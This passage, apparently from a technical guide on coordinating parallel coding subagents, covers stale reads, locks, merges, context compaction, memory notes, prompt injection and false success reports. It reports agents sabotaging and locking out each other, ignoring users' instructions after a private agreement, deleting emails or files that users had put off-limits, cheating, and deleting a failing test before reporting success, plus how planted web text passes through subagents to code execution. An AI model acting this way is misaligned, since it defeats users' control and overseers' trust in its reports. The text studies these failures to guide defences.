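If the subagents had shared one folder, B's tests would probably have failed at minute 9, when B could still fix its calls easily, unless the tests used a stand-in for `format_date`, as tests often do. But a shared folder also exposes unfinished edits. If a third subagent ran its tests while A was halfway through updating the calls, the tests would fail for a reason unrelated to its own work, and it might try to repair A's code.

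Agents are especially prone to stale reads because they are slow. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a file and acting on it, whereas the action itself takes milliseconds. Suppose other subagents change `dates.py` at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of a change in the four minutes between B's read and B's edit is

1 − e^(−4/10) = 0.33

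or one in three. For an ordinary program that waits ten milliseconds between reading and writing, the chance would be about one in 60,000.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a stale read on a live cluster, a set of machines that run a company's services. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Another had to set up a "canary", a trial copy of one service. The first agent listed the faulty services before the canary existed. The second read the service's version at 4.5 seconds, while it was still faulty, and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds the first agent repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still faulty and ready to receive customers' traffic. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the right version.

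### What copies, ownership, locks and merge checks prevent

| Measure | Prevents | Still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate working copies | Overwriting another instance's files, or seeing its unfinished edits | Stale reads, conflicting decisions, conflicts at the merge |
| One owner per file | Lost updates, two edits to the same lines | Stale reads of other owners' files, gaps between files |
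| Locks | Changes to a file while another instance relies on it | Deadlock, long waits, locks that nobody releases |
| Merge checks | Accepting combined code that fails a test | Faults that no test covers |

File ownership takes the least work of these, and the migration already has most of it. But the two agents in the canary case never changed the same object either, and the failure came from what they read.

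Dividing ownership of the code among agents can also leave necessary work undone. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's call stack, its record of which functions are running, but no agent provided it because it lay between modules with different owners. The team's version failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed, and 69 of those tests needed that access.

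A lock gives one instance the use of a file and makes the others wait. Suppose instance A has locked `dates.py` and needs `orders.py`, while instance B has locked `orders.py` and needs `dates.py`. Neither can finish, and neither will release its lock until it finishes. Requiring instances to take locks in alphabetical order would prevent this, since B would have to lock `dates.py` first. But it is seldom clear at the start which files an agent will need.

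The main alternative to locks is a *version check*, in which a save succeeds only if the file hasn't changed since the instance read it. If A and B both read version 7 and B saves version 8, A's save fails, and A has to read the file again. This prevents a lost update. It would not have prevented the stale read in the timeline, even in a shared folder, because B saved `billing.py`, which no other instance had changed. To prevent the stale read, the check would have to cover every file B had read.

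Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, with ten trials of each. Without any coordination, the two agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as they would have in sequence, but only 13 percent of trials ended correctly. With locks, most trials ended correctly, but the agents saved almost no time. They deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial, because both read widely at the start and each one's read locks then blocked the other's changes. When a version check made an agent restart its whole task after a conflict, the two agents took longer than they would have in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

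The paper's own system, CoAgent, notifies an agent of changes and lets it redo only the affected work. With CoAgent, the pairs ran 1.4 times as fast as in sequence, but correctness was about 5 percent lower. CoAgent has to be able to undo changes, so an action such as sending an email must wait until the agents ahead of it have finished. Since every pair was built to conflict, the experiment overstates how much locks would slow tasks that rarely overlap.

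The software company Cursor had similar trouble with locks. Its agents coordinated through a shared file, and Cursor reports that twenty of them slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some agents failed while holding a lock. In another account, Cursor says that agents forgot to release locks and that more prompting didn't help. Version checks were more robust, but without a hierarchy the agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. Cursor then divided the agents into planners and workers.

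### Why a clean merge can still break the program

Git merges two copies of a project by comparing each with the version they both started from. It reports a conflict when both copies have changed the same lines or adjacent ones. In the timeline, A changed `dates.py` and B changed `billing.py`, so Git merged them without a conflict.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. A textual conflict stops the merge. With a build conflict, the text merges but the program fails to compile or fails automated code analysis. With a semantic conflict, the program builds but its parts rely on contradictory assumptions. In many compiled languages, B's missing argument would be a build conflict. Python normally checks arguments only when a call runs, so the service could start and then fail on its first invoice.

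*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that a compiler would also miss. One agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping copies of prices in a temporary store, called a cache. It also makes the existing update function delete the cached copy of any price it changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone. After the merge, a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, but customers still see 100 because the new function doesn't clear the cache.

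How often this happens is much less certain. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a Python library for building websites, and combining the changes caused a new failure in only one of 834 runs. That rate is probably too low for unreviewed work, because developers may already have made the original pairs compatible. The researchers then wrote tasks in which one change altered a real Django function that the other change had to use, and 105 of 108 runs failed, a rate that is high by design.

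Their first attempt at grading found many more failures, most of them false. They had run each change alone against only its own tests, but had run the combined changes against both sets. If one change broke the other task's tests by itself, the failure was wrongly attributed to combining them. An orchestrator investigating a failed merge can avoid this mistake by also running the full set of tests on each copy separately.

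Giving the second agent a short description of the other agent's finished change helped a lot, and 89 of the 108 constructed runs succeeded. In the timeline, A could send B a message at minute 4 saying that `format_date` now needs a second argument. Real messages would often be less helpful than those in the experiment, which were complete, accurate and available before the second agent started.

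*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes CAID, a system that combines several of these measures. A manager agent works out how the parts of a job depend on each other and assigns each part only after the parts it depends on are finished. Each agent works in its own copy of the files and tests its work. According to figures that Yang and colleagues cite, CAID scored 63.3 percent with separate copies and 55.5 percent when the agents shared one folder, while a single agent scored 57.2 percent. The last two scores are close enough that the difference may be chance, but the team apparently lost its whole advantage over a single agent without separate copies.

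### Results that arrive too late

Suppose subagent B is slow, so at minute 30 the orchestrator stops waiting and starts a replacement on the same 30 files while B is still running. At minute 33, B overwrites the replacement's version of `billing.py`, and at minute 34 it reports that all its tests pass. The two subagents have duplicated work, the replacement's update to `billing.py` is lost, and B's report covers files that the replacement is still changing.

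Large differences in running time are normal. Anthropic warns that one agent in a team may finish in two minutes and another in twenty, so the coordinator has to handle partly finished work. In the example, the orchestrator could confirm that B has stopped before starting the replacement. It could also give each attempt its own working copy and merge only one. If B has finished and the replacement has barely started, B's attempt may be the better one to keep.

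Corrections can arrive late too. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which one agent announces a plan and a second corrects it, but a third has already started on the original. If the user changes the date format at minute 10, the orchestrator has to put the new format in later briefs and find out which files the running subagents have already converted.

### Cognition's argument about unstated decisions

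In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a well-known article by Walden Yan that argues against parallel subagents. Yan argued that an agent's actions involve decisions it never states. For example, a subagent that writes a helper function also decides what to name it, how to handle errors and what to do with an empty value. An agent working alone can follow its earlier choices because they are in its context, but parallel subagents can't see each other's choices and may choose differently.

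A summary called *Cognition / Devin* gives the example of subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game, and the orchestrator has to combine them.

Yan also recommended giving subagents everything the main agent had seen. But he thought parallel subagents would still use conflicting styles, write code that doesn't fit together and duplicate each other's work (jxnl.co, 2025). Shared history includes only decisions made before the subagents start. Even a fork in Claude Code, which inherits the whole conversation, doesn't see what the other forks decide afterwards.

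The argument is strongest for design work, where many choices are still open. It is weaker for the migration, because the conversion table settles most choices in advance, and it barely applies to subagents that only read and report.

Cognition revised its position in April 2026, announcing that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways (Cognition, 2026). According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the follow-up article, Cognition still recommends that only one agent write at a time, while others review or advise. For larger jobs, a manager agent divides the work among child agents. Cognition calls groups of agents that negotiate without a hierarchy "mostly a distraction".

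The company has changed its advice on sharing context more than its advice to let only one agent write. By design, Devin's review agent starts without the coding agent's history, and it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58 percent of them severe. ZenML doesn't report how many bugs the coding agent would have found by rechecking its own work, so the benefit of the second context is unclear. In the manager arrangement, child agents can work on different parts of a project at once, so the rule of one writer seems to apply within each part rather than across the whole project.

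### Coding agents in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents working in parallel on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program. It saw only its own feature's description but could message the other agent at any time. The two features were compatible but usually involved the same code. Khatua and colleagues merged the results, used a small model to settle trivial differences such as indentation, and ran both features' tests. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features.

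Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. If the single agent succeeded on about 50 percent, at least 25 of the pairs' 75 failures per 100 tasks were scaffold failures. Each agent had its own limit of 100 actions, so a tighter budget can't explain the gap.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4 percent of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines but never discuss what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42 percent, an agent had clearly said what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining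 26 percent the agents communicated badly, for instance by leaving a question unanswered.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is likely if each extra agent adds a feature that must also work. If each feature succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57 percent success with three agents and 47 percent with four. The measured decline is steeper, which suggests that the agents increasingly interfered with each other.

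CooperBench measures what happens when someone divides work badly. The two features in each task overlap on purpose, and their reference solutions conflict in 77.3 percent of tasks. A sensible orchestrator would often give both features to one subagent. The models it tested are from 2025, and newer ones appear to coordinate better.

### Larger groups and newer models

In August 2026 Anthropic published more detail on how its agents worked together on the fantasy game. Groups of 10 to 80 agents ran for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents combined their work through pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. Eighty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and 80 Claude Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they left most of them unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

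Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping out of each other's files. Anthropic measured this by taking the share of each file that other agents had written and averaging it, with more weight on files where the agent had written more itself. An agent that wrote 80 percent of one file and 20 percent of another would score

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

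A score of 0 means the agent shared no files. The median agent scored low with both models. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had both a relatively high score and a high rate of merged changes.

Agents that work in separate files have in effect adopted file ownership without being told to, which isn't necessarily a fault. All the games were poor, so the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's closer collaboration produces better software.

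Current commercial agents can benefit somewhat from sharing a workspace. Lyu, Yin and Zhang had Codex build whole programs for randomly chosen tasks from two benchmarks, with and without subagents. Subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. The gain was larger on the hard tasks of one benchmark, partly because single agents stopped checking their work too early.

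In much longer runs on three hard tasks, the teams broke working code more often and more severely. Many of the breaks came from an edit to code that every input passes through. While rebuilding a compiler, for example, an orchestrator added an error check that rejected every line importing another file. It then ran 27 checks of its own, but all used one-line programs, so none revealed the problem. Single agents made this kind of mistake too, so concurrency isn't the only cause. But 2 of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

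### Crowded queues and incompatible goals

Agents can also obstruct each other without changing any file. In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one request in 20,500. A common remedy is for an agent to double its wait after each refusal. If the first wait is one second, ten refusals take about 17 minutes, compared with a third of a second for an agent that asks 30 times a second. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, though it expects the result to depend on the model and its instructions. A limit built into the queue would not depend on the model or its instructions.

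In its conflicting-migration experiment, Anthropic told three instances of the same model to convert the same Python service, each to a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own. Anthropic classified the conflicts as ending by force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up) or truce (all agreed to stop), or as not settled.

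- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.
- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most runs settled within two hours.
- With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

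These agents had no orchestrator, and a competent orchestrator would not give three subagents incompatible instructions for the same service. But two developers could do this by accident if each started an agent on the same code. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The losing agents accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions, though no user had approved the agreement.

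## Notes and outside text that later instances take on trust

A shared file can also mislead an instance that starts long after the writer has finished, because the reader has the text without the context in which it was written. If a progress file contains "tests pass", the reader can't tell which tests ran or on which version of the code, and it may carry on without checking. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term *memorization hallucination* for cases where an agent assumes its memory is accurate without validating it.

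Notes go wrong in four main ways, which call for different checks:

| Problem | Example from the migration's progress file | Where the problem shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False when written | "Group 2: 30 files converted", after the subagent missed one | The subagent's transcript, or the files |
| Stale | "Group 1: tests pass", before another subagent changed a shared function | Only the current files |
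| A guess recorded as a fact | "`test_invoices` fails at random, ignore it", after one failure and one pass | The transcript, which contains just two runs of the test |
| Planted by an outsider | A "project rule" that an instance copied from a web page | The origin of the text |

Suppose the first subagent in the database migration finishes, and the orchestrator writes "Group 1: done, tests pass" in the progress file. The third subagent then changes a helper function that two of group 1's files use, which breaks those files, but nobody updates the note. Later, a new instance takes over, reads the progress file and skips group 1. Reading the first subagent's transcript wouldn't reveal the problem, because the tests did pass at the time. Unlike a stale read, which affects only the instance that has it in context, a stale note can mislead every later instance until someone corrects it.

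### How much harm stored notes do

An agent's notes can contain errors from the moment it writes them. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the memory files of an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On accounting tasks, the agent invented some records and duplicated others. It got no counting questions right, even with hints about how to organise its files. The main cause was missing and invented records rather than bad arithmetic.

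*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first step where they differed and classified the cause. In 52 percent of cases, the agent had followed a stored item. The item was wrong in 20 percent of all cases. In the rest of the 52 percent, the agent applied a valid item where it didn't belong, misused it or overlooked a better one.

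The remaining 48 percent had no visible link to memory. Some of these may be due to chance, since an agent that solves a task 80 percent of the time will solve it three times in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) and can still fail on the fourth attempt. A simple comparison of results with and without memory would therefore attribute too many failures to the notes.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured the effect of wrong notes more directly by inserting errors into an agent's memory. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and the agent quoted the altered record in 97 percent of its wrong answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80 percent of the wrong values were still in memory. When the agent reviewed its work without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of these cases. Even when told, it mostly blamed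 the way it had answered, because the record seemed to support the answer. The experiment used one fairly small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, in 20 scenarios, so stronger models may notice more errors.

A wrong note can also produce more wrong notes. Suppose an instance reads that `test_invoices` fails at random, so it ignores a real failure and writes "all tests pass except the known random one". The next instance has two notes that agree, although both rest on the same two test runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes this loop, in which a faulty rule shapes a later run and the agent derives the rule again from the record of that run. According to the paper, such errors don't inevitably grow, because memory maintenance can remove the later entries too.

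Wrong records hurt an agent's performance even if no new records are added. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested a driving agent that looks up similar past cases and tends to imitate them. When the researchers added errors to its initial records and then kept the records fixed, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks.

### How compaction turns a prohibition into a task

Compaction has the same weakness as a note, because the instance that continues from a summary can't see what the summary leaves out. Suppose that at 10:05 the user adds an instruction to the migration, telling the agent to leave `billing.py` alone until the accounting team has agreed to the change.

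1. The orchestrator tells the second subagent to skip `billing.py`, and the subagents convert the other 119 files.
2. At 10:50 the orchestrator's context is almost full, so the scaffold asks the model for a summary from which it can continue.
3. The model writes "119 of 120 files converted, tests pass. Remaining: `billing.py`."
4. The scaffold replaces the older messages with this summary. The user's instruction is now only in the transcript on disk.
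5. The instance looks for the next step, finds one unconverted file and converts it.
6. It writes "120 of 120 files done" in the progress file, which leaves later instances no sign of the exception.

Everything in the summary is true, but without the instruction, the instance has to work out why one file is unconverted, and the obvious explanation is that the job isn't finished.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, produced this failure with an email agent running gpt-oss-120b. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In the paper's example session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails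 and spam.

The summary left out the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails. The agent deleted emails in 37 percent of the sessions without the instruction in the summary and 8 percent of those with it. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because the rest of the summary still described the job as deleting emails.

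Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by a request that broke the rule. No model complied when the rule was in its context. After one compaction, the models complied 30 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent when they had never seen the rule. In 81 runs after compaction, the models broke the rule in 40 percent of the runs where the summary had dropped it and in none where it had been kept.

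Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 1 of 15 runs when it used its own summaries and in 8 of 15 when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent can therefore seem careful mainly because it writes good summaries. Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, by 50 percentage points after compaction. They rose by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database.

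Chen's summaries were extremely short, which exaggerates the problem. Summaries limited to 300 words kept 88 percent of the rules, while those limited to 15 words kept only 23 percent. An ordinary coding agent can write a much longer summary, though it also has far more to summarise.

### What current agents lose

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The agent must not copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. Summaries had lost an average of 0.92 of these three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, although the scaffold's instructions explicitly included keeping constraints.

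If every compaction dropped each surviving rule with the same probability as the first, only about 3 percent of the rules would remain after ten:

(1 − 0.92/3)^10 = 0.03

In fact about 36 percent remained, probably mainly because the average combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

Agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led to the loss of the rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

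They also studied 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them. It lost 6 percent of requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has written, but it can't tell from an untouched `billing.py` that the user asked it to leave that file alone.

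Far fewer constraints survived in Wang and colleagues' main tests, 17 percent on average. These tests mostly used small open models and inserted a single constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7 and 98 percent, depending on the material and the instructions for the summary. The 81 percent figure is probably closer to what users of current coding agents experience, but even at that rate, each compaction would lose about one constraint in five.

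The problem barely shows up in benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the scaffold compacted their contexts early or late, because their work was saved on disk and the goal never changed. In the migration, an agent that converted `billing.py` against the user's wishes would score higher if the benchmark counted converted files.

### Progress files and projects declared finished too early

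Developers often rely on written handovers for work that spans many contexts. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a scaffold in which an initial instance prepares the project and later instances each continue the work. A summary with the same title lists the failures that led to this design. Some agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway through, leaving broken code with no explanation. In other cases, a later instance saw how much already worked and declared the whole project finished.

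A progress file alone can encourage that second mistake, because it mostly records what other instances have done. Anthropic's scaffold therefore adds a list of every required feature, each with a flag that shows whether it passes its tests. If 25 of an application's 40 required features work, the application can look finished, but an instance can see from the list that 15 features still need to be built. According to a write-up by the conference organiser AI Engineer of a talk by Anthropic staff, the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. An agent can still damage a list stored this way.

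The flags are also notes, so they can be false or stale. Anthropic's later example code requires observable evidence before a task counts as complete, according to SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents*. Under this rule, every feature starts out marked as failing, so an instance that forgets to update a flag causes some repeated work but doesn't hide a missing feature.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tends to wrap up early when it nears its context limit, but for a different reason. Anthropic found that a reset, which starts a fresh instance with a written handover, fixed this. Compaction didn't, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. But each reset makes the work depend more on notes, so a developer who uses resets also needs a feature list, or something like it, to prevent the other kind of early finish.

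Anthropic's engineer also limited what went into the notes. The agent that planned the applications described what the product should do and its general technical design, but left the details to the agents that built it. If the planner had gotten a detail wrong, the error could have spread through all the later work. In the migration, the equivalent would be to write "find out how the new library handles time zones" in the progress file instead of a plausible guess.

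### When text from outside becomes an instruction

A web page or file can mislead an agent in the same way as a bad note, but its author may have intended it to. *Prompt injection* happens when an agent obeys text in a web page, file or message as if its user had written it. A model receives the user's request and the results of its tools as text in the same context, so it has to judge whether a sentence is an instruction to follow or content to read. An outsider can write text that makes the model likely to judge wrongly.

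The consequences depend on the agent's tools. If it can only write answers, it might give a wrong one, but if it can run code, it might delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

Subagents complicate this because one instance can read the text while another has permission to act. Suppose a subagent in the migration reads a web page about the new database library, where someone has planted a fake technical problem and a command that supposedly fixes it. The subagent can't run commands, so it reports the problem and the fix. The orchestrator sees only a routine report from its own subagent, and asks another subagent to run the command. Security researchers call this kind of program a *confused deputy*, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

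*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested the idea on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In each trial, a user asked the system to open a file or web page that imitated an access error and included a supposed remedy. Following the remedy would have run a program that gave the attacker control of the computer, but the researchers had modified the code-running agent to record the attempt instead.

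When the planted text was on a web page, the attack succeeded in 45 to 64 percent of trials, depending on how the framework organised its agents. (These are the reported averages across models. Weighting each model's rate equally gives 49 to 77 percent.) Three older kinds of prompt injection, which didn't imitate an error, succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

The attack worked even with models that would have refused a direct request. When a user directly asked for the malicious action, GPT-4o never carried it out and refused 72 percent of the time. With the planted web page, systems running GPT-4o tried to run the program in 58 to 90 percent of trials. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

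The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all from 2024, so these rates are not estimates for the agents of late 2026. They ranged from 2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100 percent for GPT-4o-mini in one AutoGen arrangement, so a rate for one model in one scaffold is weak evidence about another. But in any system where subagents read outside text and an orchestrator acts on their reports, text from a page can pass through a report to an instance with more permissions.

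Triedman and colleagues didn't test a lone agent that could both read the page and run the code, so their results don't show how many of the failures came from dividing the work. Such an agent would at least have the suspicious page in its context when it decided whether to run the command. But the agent reading the planted text would also be able to act on it, with no other instance to object.

### Permissions that pass to every subagent

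A subagent has *inherited permissions* if it can do everything the instance that started it can do. This is convenient because the orchestrator doesn't have to predict what the subagent will need. But if the orchestrator in the migration can browse the web, run commands and read the database password, all four subagents can too, even though none needs all three to convert its files.

More instances also tend to read more outside text. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains planted instructions and an instance obeys them one time in 50. A lone agent that reads 60 pages has about a 6 percent chance of meeting at least one such page. Four subagents that read 50 pages each have an 18 percent chance between them:

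1 − 0.999^200 = 0.18

The chance that an instance obeys the text is about 0.4 percent per job for the team and 0.12 percent for the lone agent. A company that runs 1,000 jobs would expect about four incidents with teams and about one with lone agents. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every instance has enough permissions to do harm. If only one of the four subagents had those permissions, and no instance acted on another's reports, the team's figure would fall to 0.1 percent.

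If an instance copies planted text from a web page into shared memory, later instances can read it even after the page is gone, and the note may look like any other. *Claude Managed Agents* warns that Anthropic's memory stores let agents both read and write by default, and recommends read-only access for material that an agent doesn't need to change. However, an agent with read-only access to a store can't save what it learns there.

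### What the defences cost

The protection against compaction that uses the fewest tokens is to keep constraints out of the text that the model summarises. Chen's method puts the rules back into the context after each compaction, which reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens. When Chen put the same rules in the system message, which the scaffold preserved, compaction caused no increase in violations. This works well for rules that the developer knows in advance, but users add many of theirs during the job.

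Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any constraints into a separate list. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of them. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing gets half right, the share of responses that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of context. Such a list also needs a way to remove entries, or `billing.py` might stay off limits long after the accounting team had agreed to changes.

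By contrast, no model scored better when Salle and colleagues' scaffold saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to 0.24. An instance that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to search the file for it.

Source labels help when notes have lost the restrictions on their use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes "authority collapse", in which an agent rewrites its memory and keeps a claim but drops those restrictions. For example, "accounting may approve the change to `billing.py`" could become "change to `billing.py` approved". Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of a memory system and a model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

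A label in a note is still text, however. If an instance writes its own labels, planted text can persuade it to write a false one, so the scaffold should add them from its own record of which tool or user supplied the text. A useful entry in the migration's progress file might be:

```
Group 1: tests pass
  evidence: test run in subagent 1's transcript, call 97
  version:  3f9c2a1 (10:14)
```

The second line lets a later instance see what ran. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* links each stored lesson to its original run for the same reason, and this reduced the harm from memory. In one of its cases, a wrong rule made an agent fail a task it could otherwise solve, even though the run that produced the rule contradicted it. Checking the evidence uses tokens, however, and an agent that opened every transcript would lose the benefit of having notes.

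The third line deals with stale notes better than an expiry date would. Suppose a change that could break group 1 arrives every ten minutes on average. After seven minutes, the note is as likely to be out of date as not. In a project that nobody is editing, the note could stay true for a year. A fixed expiry time would be too long in the first case and cause unnecessary test runs in the second. Comparing the recorded Git version with the current one takes about a second, and the instance needs to rerun the tests only if they differ. If the full tests take six minutes, ten later instances that each run them as a precaution spend an hour in total.

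Many facts, such as a user's preference or a colleague's decision, have no version number. An agent can instead withdraw an old entry when a new one contradicts it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which agents with append-only notes did worse than agents without memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing the contradicted entries preserved their accuracy. But with this method, anyone who can plant a note can also remove a true one by contradicting it.

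Some systems review their notes regularly. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called dreaming, which reads past sessions and stored memories and rewrites the memories. Because it can compare the notes with the sessions, it could catch a guess recorded as a fact. It would find an outdated note only if a later session had run into the change. Developers can let it apply its edits automatically or spend time checking them first. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the agent discards each inferred rule after the task and keeps only the records of what happened. A faulty rule then can't persist on its own, but the agent has to work out its lessons again every time.

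Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do after it has been misled. Dividing permissions between subagents is not enough. The AutoGen systems that Triedman and colleagues tested already had separate agents for browsing the web and running code, but the orchestrator connected them. The restriction has to cover the whole path from outside text to running code. The scaffold could refuse to run any command that came from outside text unless a person approves it. It could also run code in a sandbox with no network access and no passwords. A sandbox that contains the user's data and can reach the internet still leaves that data exposed. On CrewAI, attacks meant to send personal information to an outsider succeeded in 3 to 65 percent of trials.

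If a person must approve every tool call, four subagents making 100 calls each will produce 400 requests in one job, and the person may stop reading them. It is better to require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm. In the migration, the subagents would not need web access if someone saved the new library's documentation in a folder beforehand, but a subagent that found a gap in the documentation would have to stop and ask.

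## Reports of success that the work does not support

A subagent's report doesn't include the work it describes. "All tests pass" is a claim, which a subagent can write even if it ran no tests. A *record* is evidence left by the work itself, such as the changed files, the test program's output, or its *exit code* (the number a program returns when it ends, where 0 normally means success).

A report can mislead even when it is true and the record supports it. Suppose 41 tests cover the second subagent's files in the database migration, and one of them, `test_refunds`, keeps failing. The subagent deletes it, runs the other 40 and reports that all remaining tests pass. The claim is true, and the output and exit code support it. Only a comparison of the files before and after the work would reveal the deleted test.

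*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real case from a study by the research organisation Transluce. An agent asked to update a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user "Integration Tests Converted", followed by a tick.

### Genuine evidence for the wrong claim

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports with the transcripts of the work they described. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of these reports, 37 percent contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work.

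The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. About 69 percent of these claims overstated what the work had achieved. Often the agent had real evidence, but for something else:

- An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done." It had pushed them to a different branch from the one the pull request used.
- An agent reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version.
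- A plugin passed a startup test that used a stand-in for the real services. The agent assured the user that it would start normally, and it hung on the next try.
- An agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line that counted the files, then reported "All clean." The code had a formatting error.

After a user objected, resolving the problem took another 4.3 user turns on average. The sample includes only unsupported claims that users noticed, so subtler ones may be more common than in the sample.

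### Error, overstatement and deception

- An *honest error* is a false claim that the agent had some reason to make, such as a misread line in a log.
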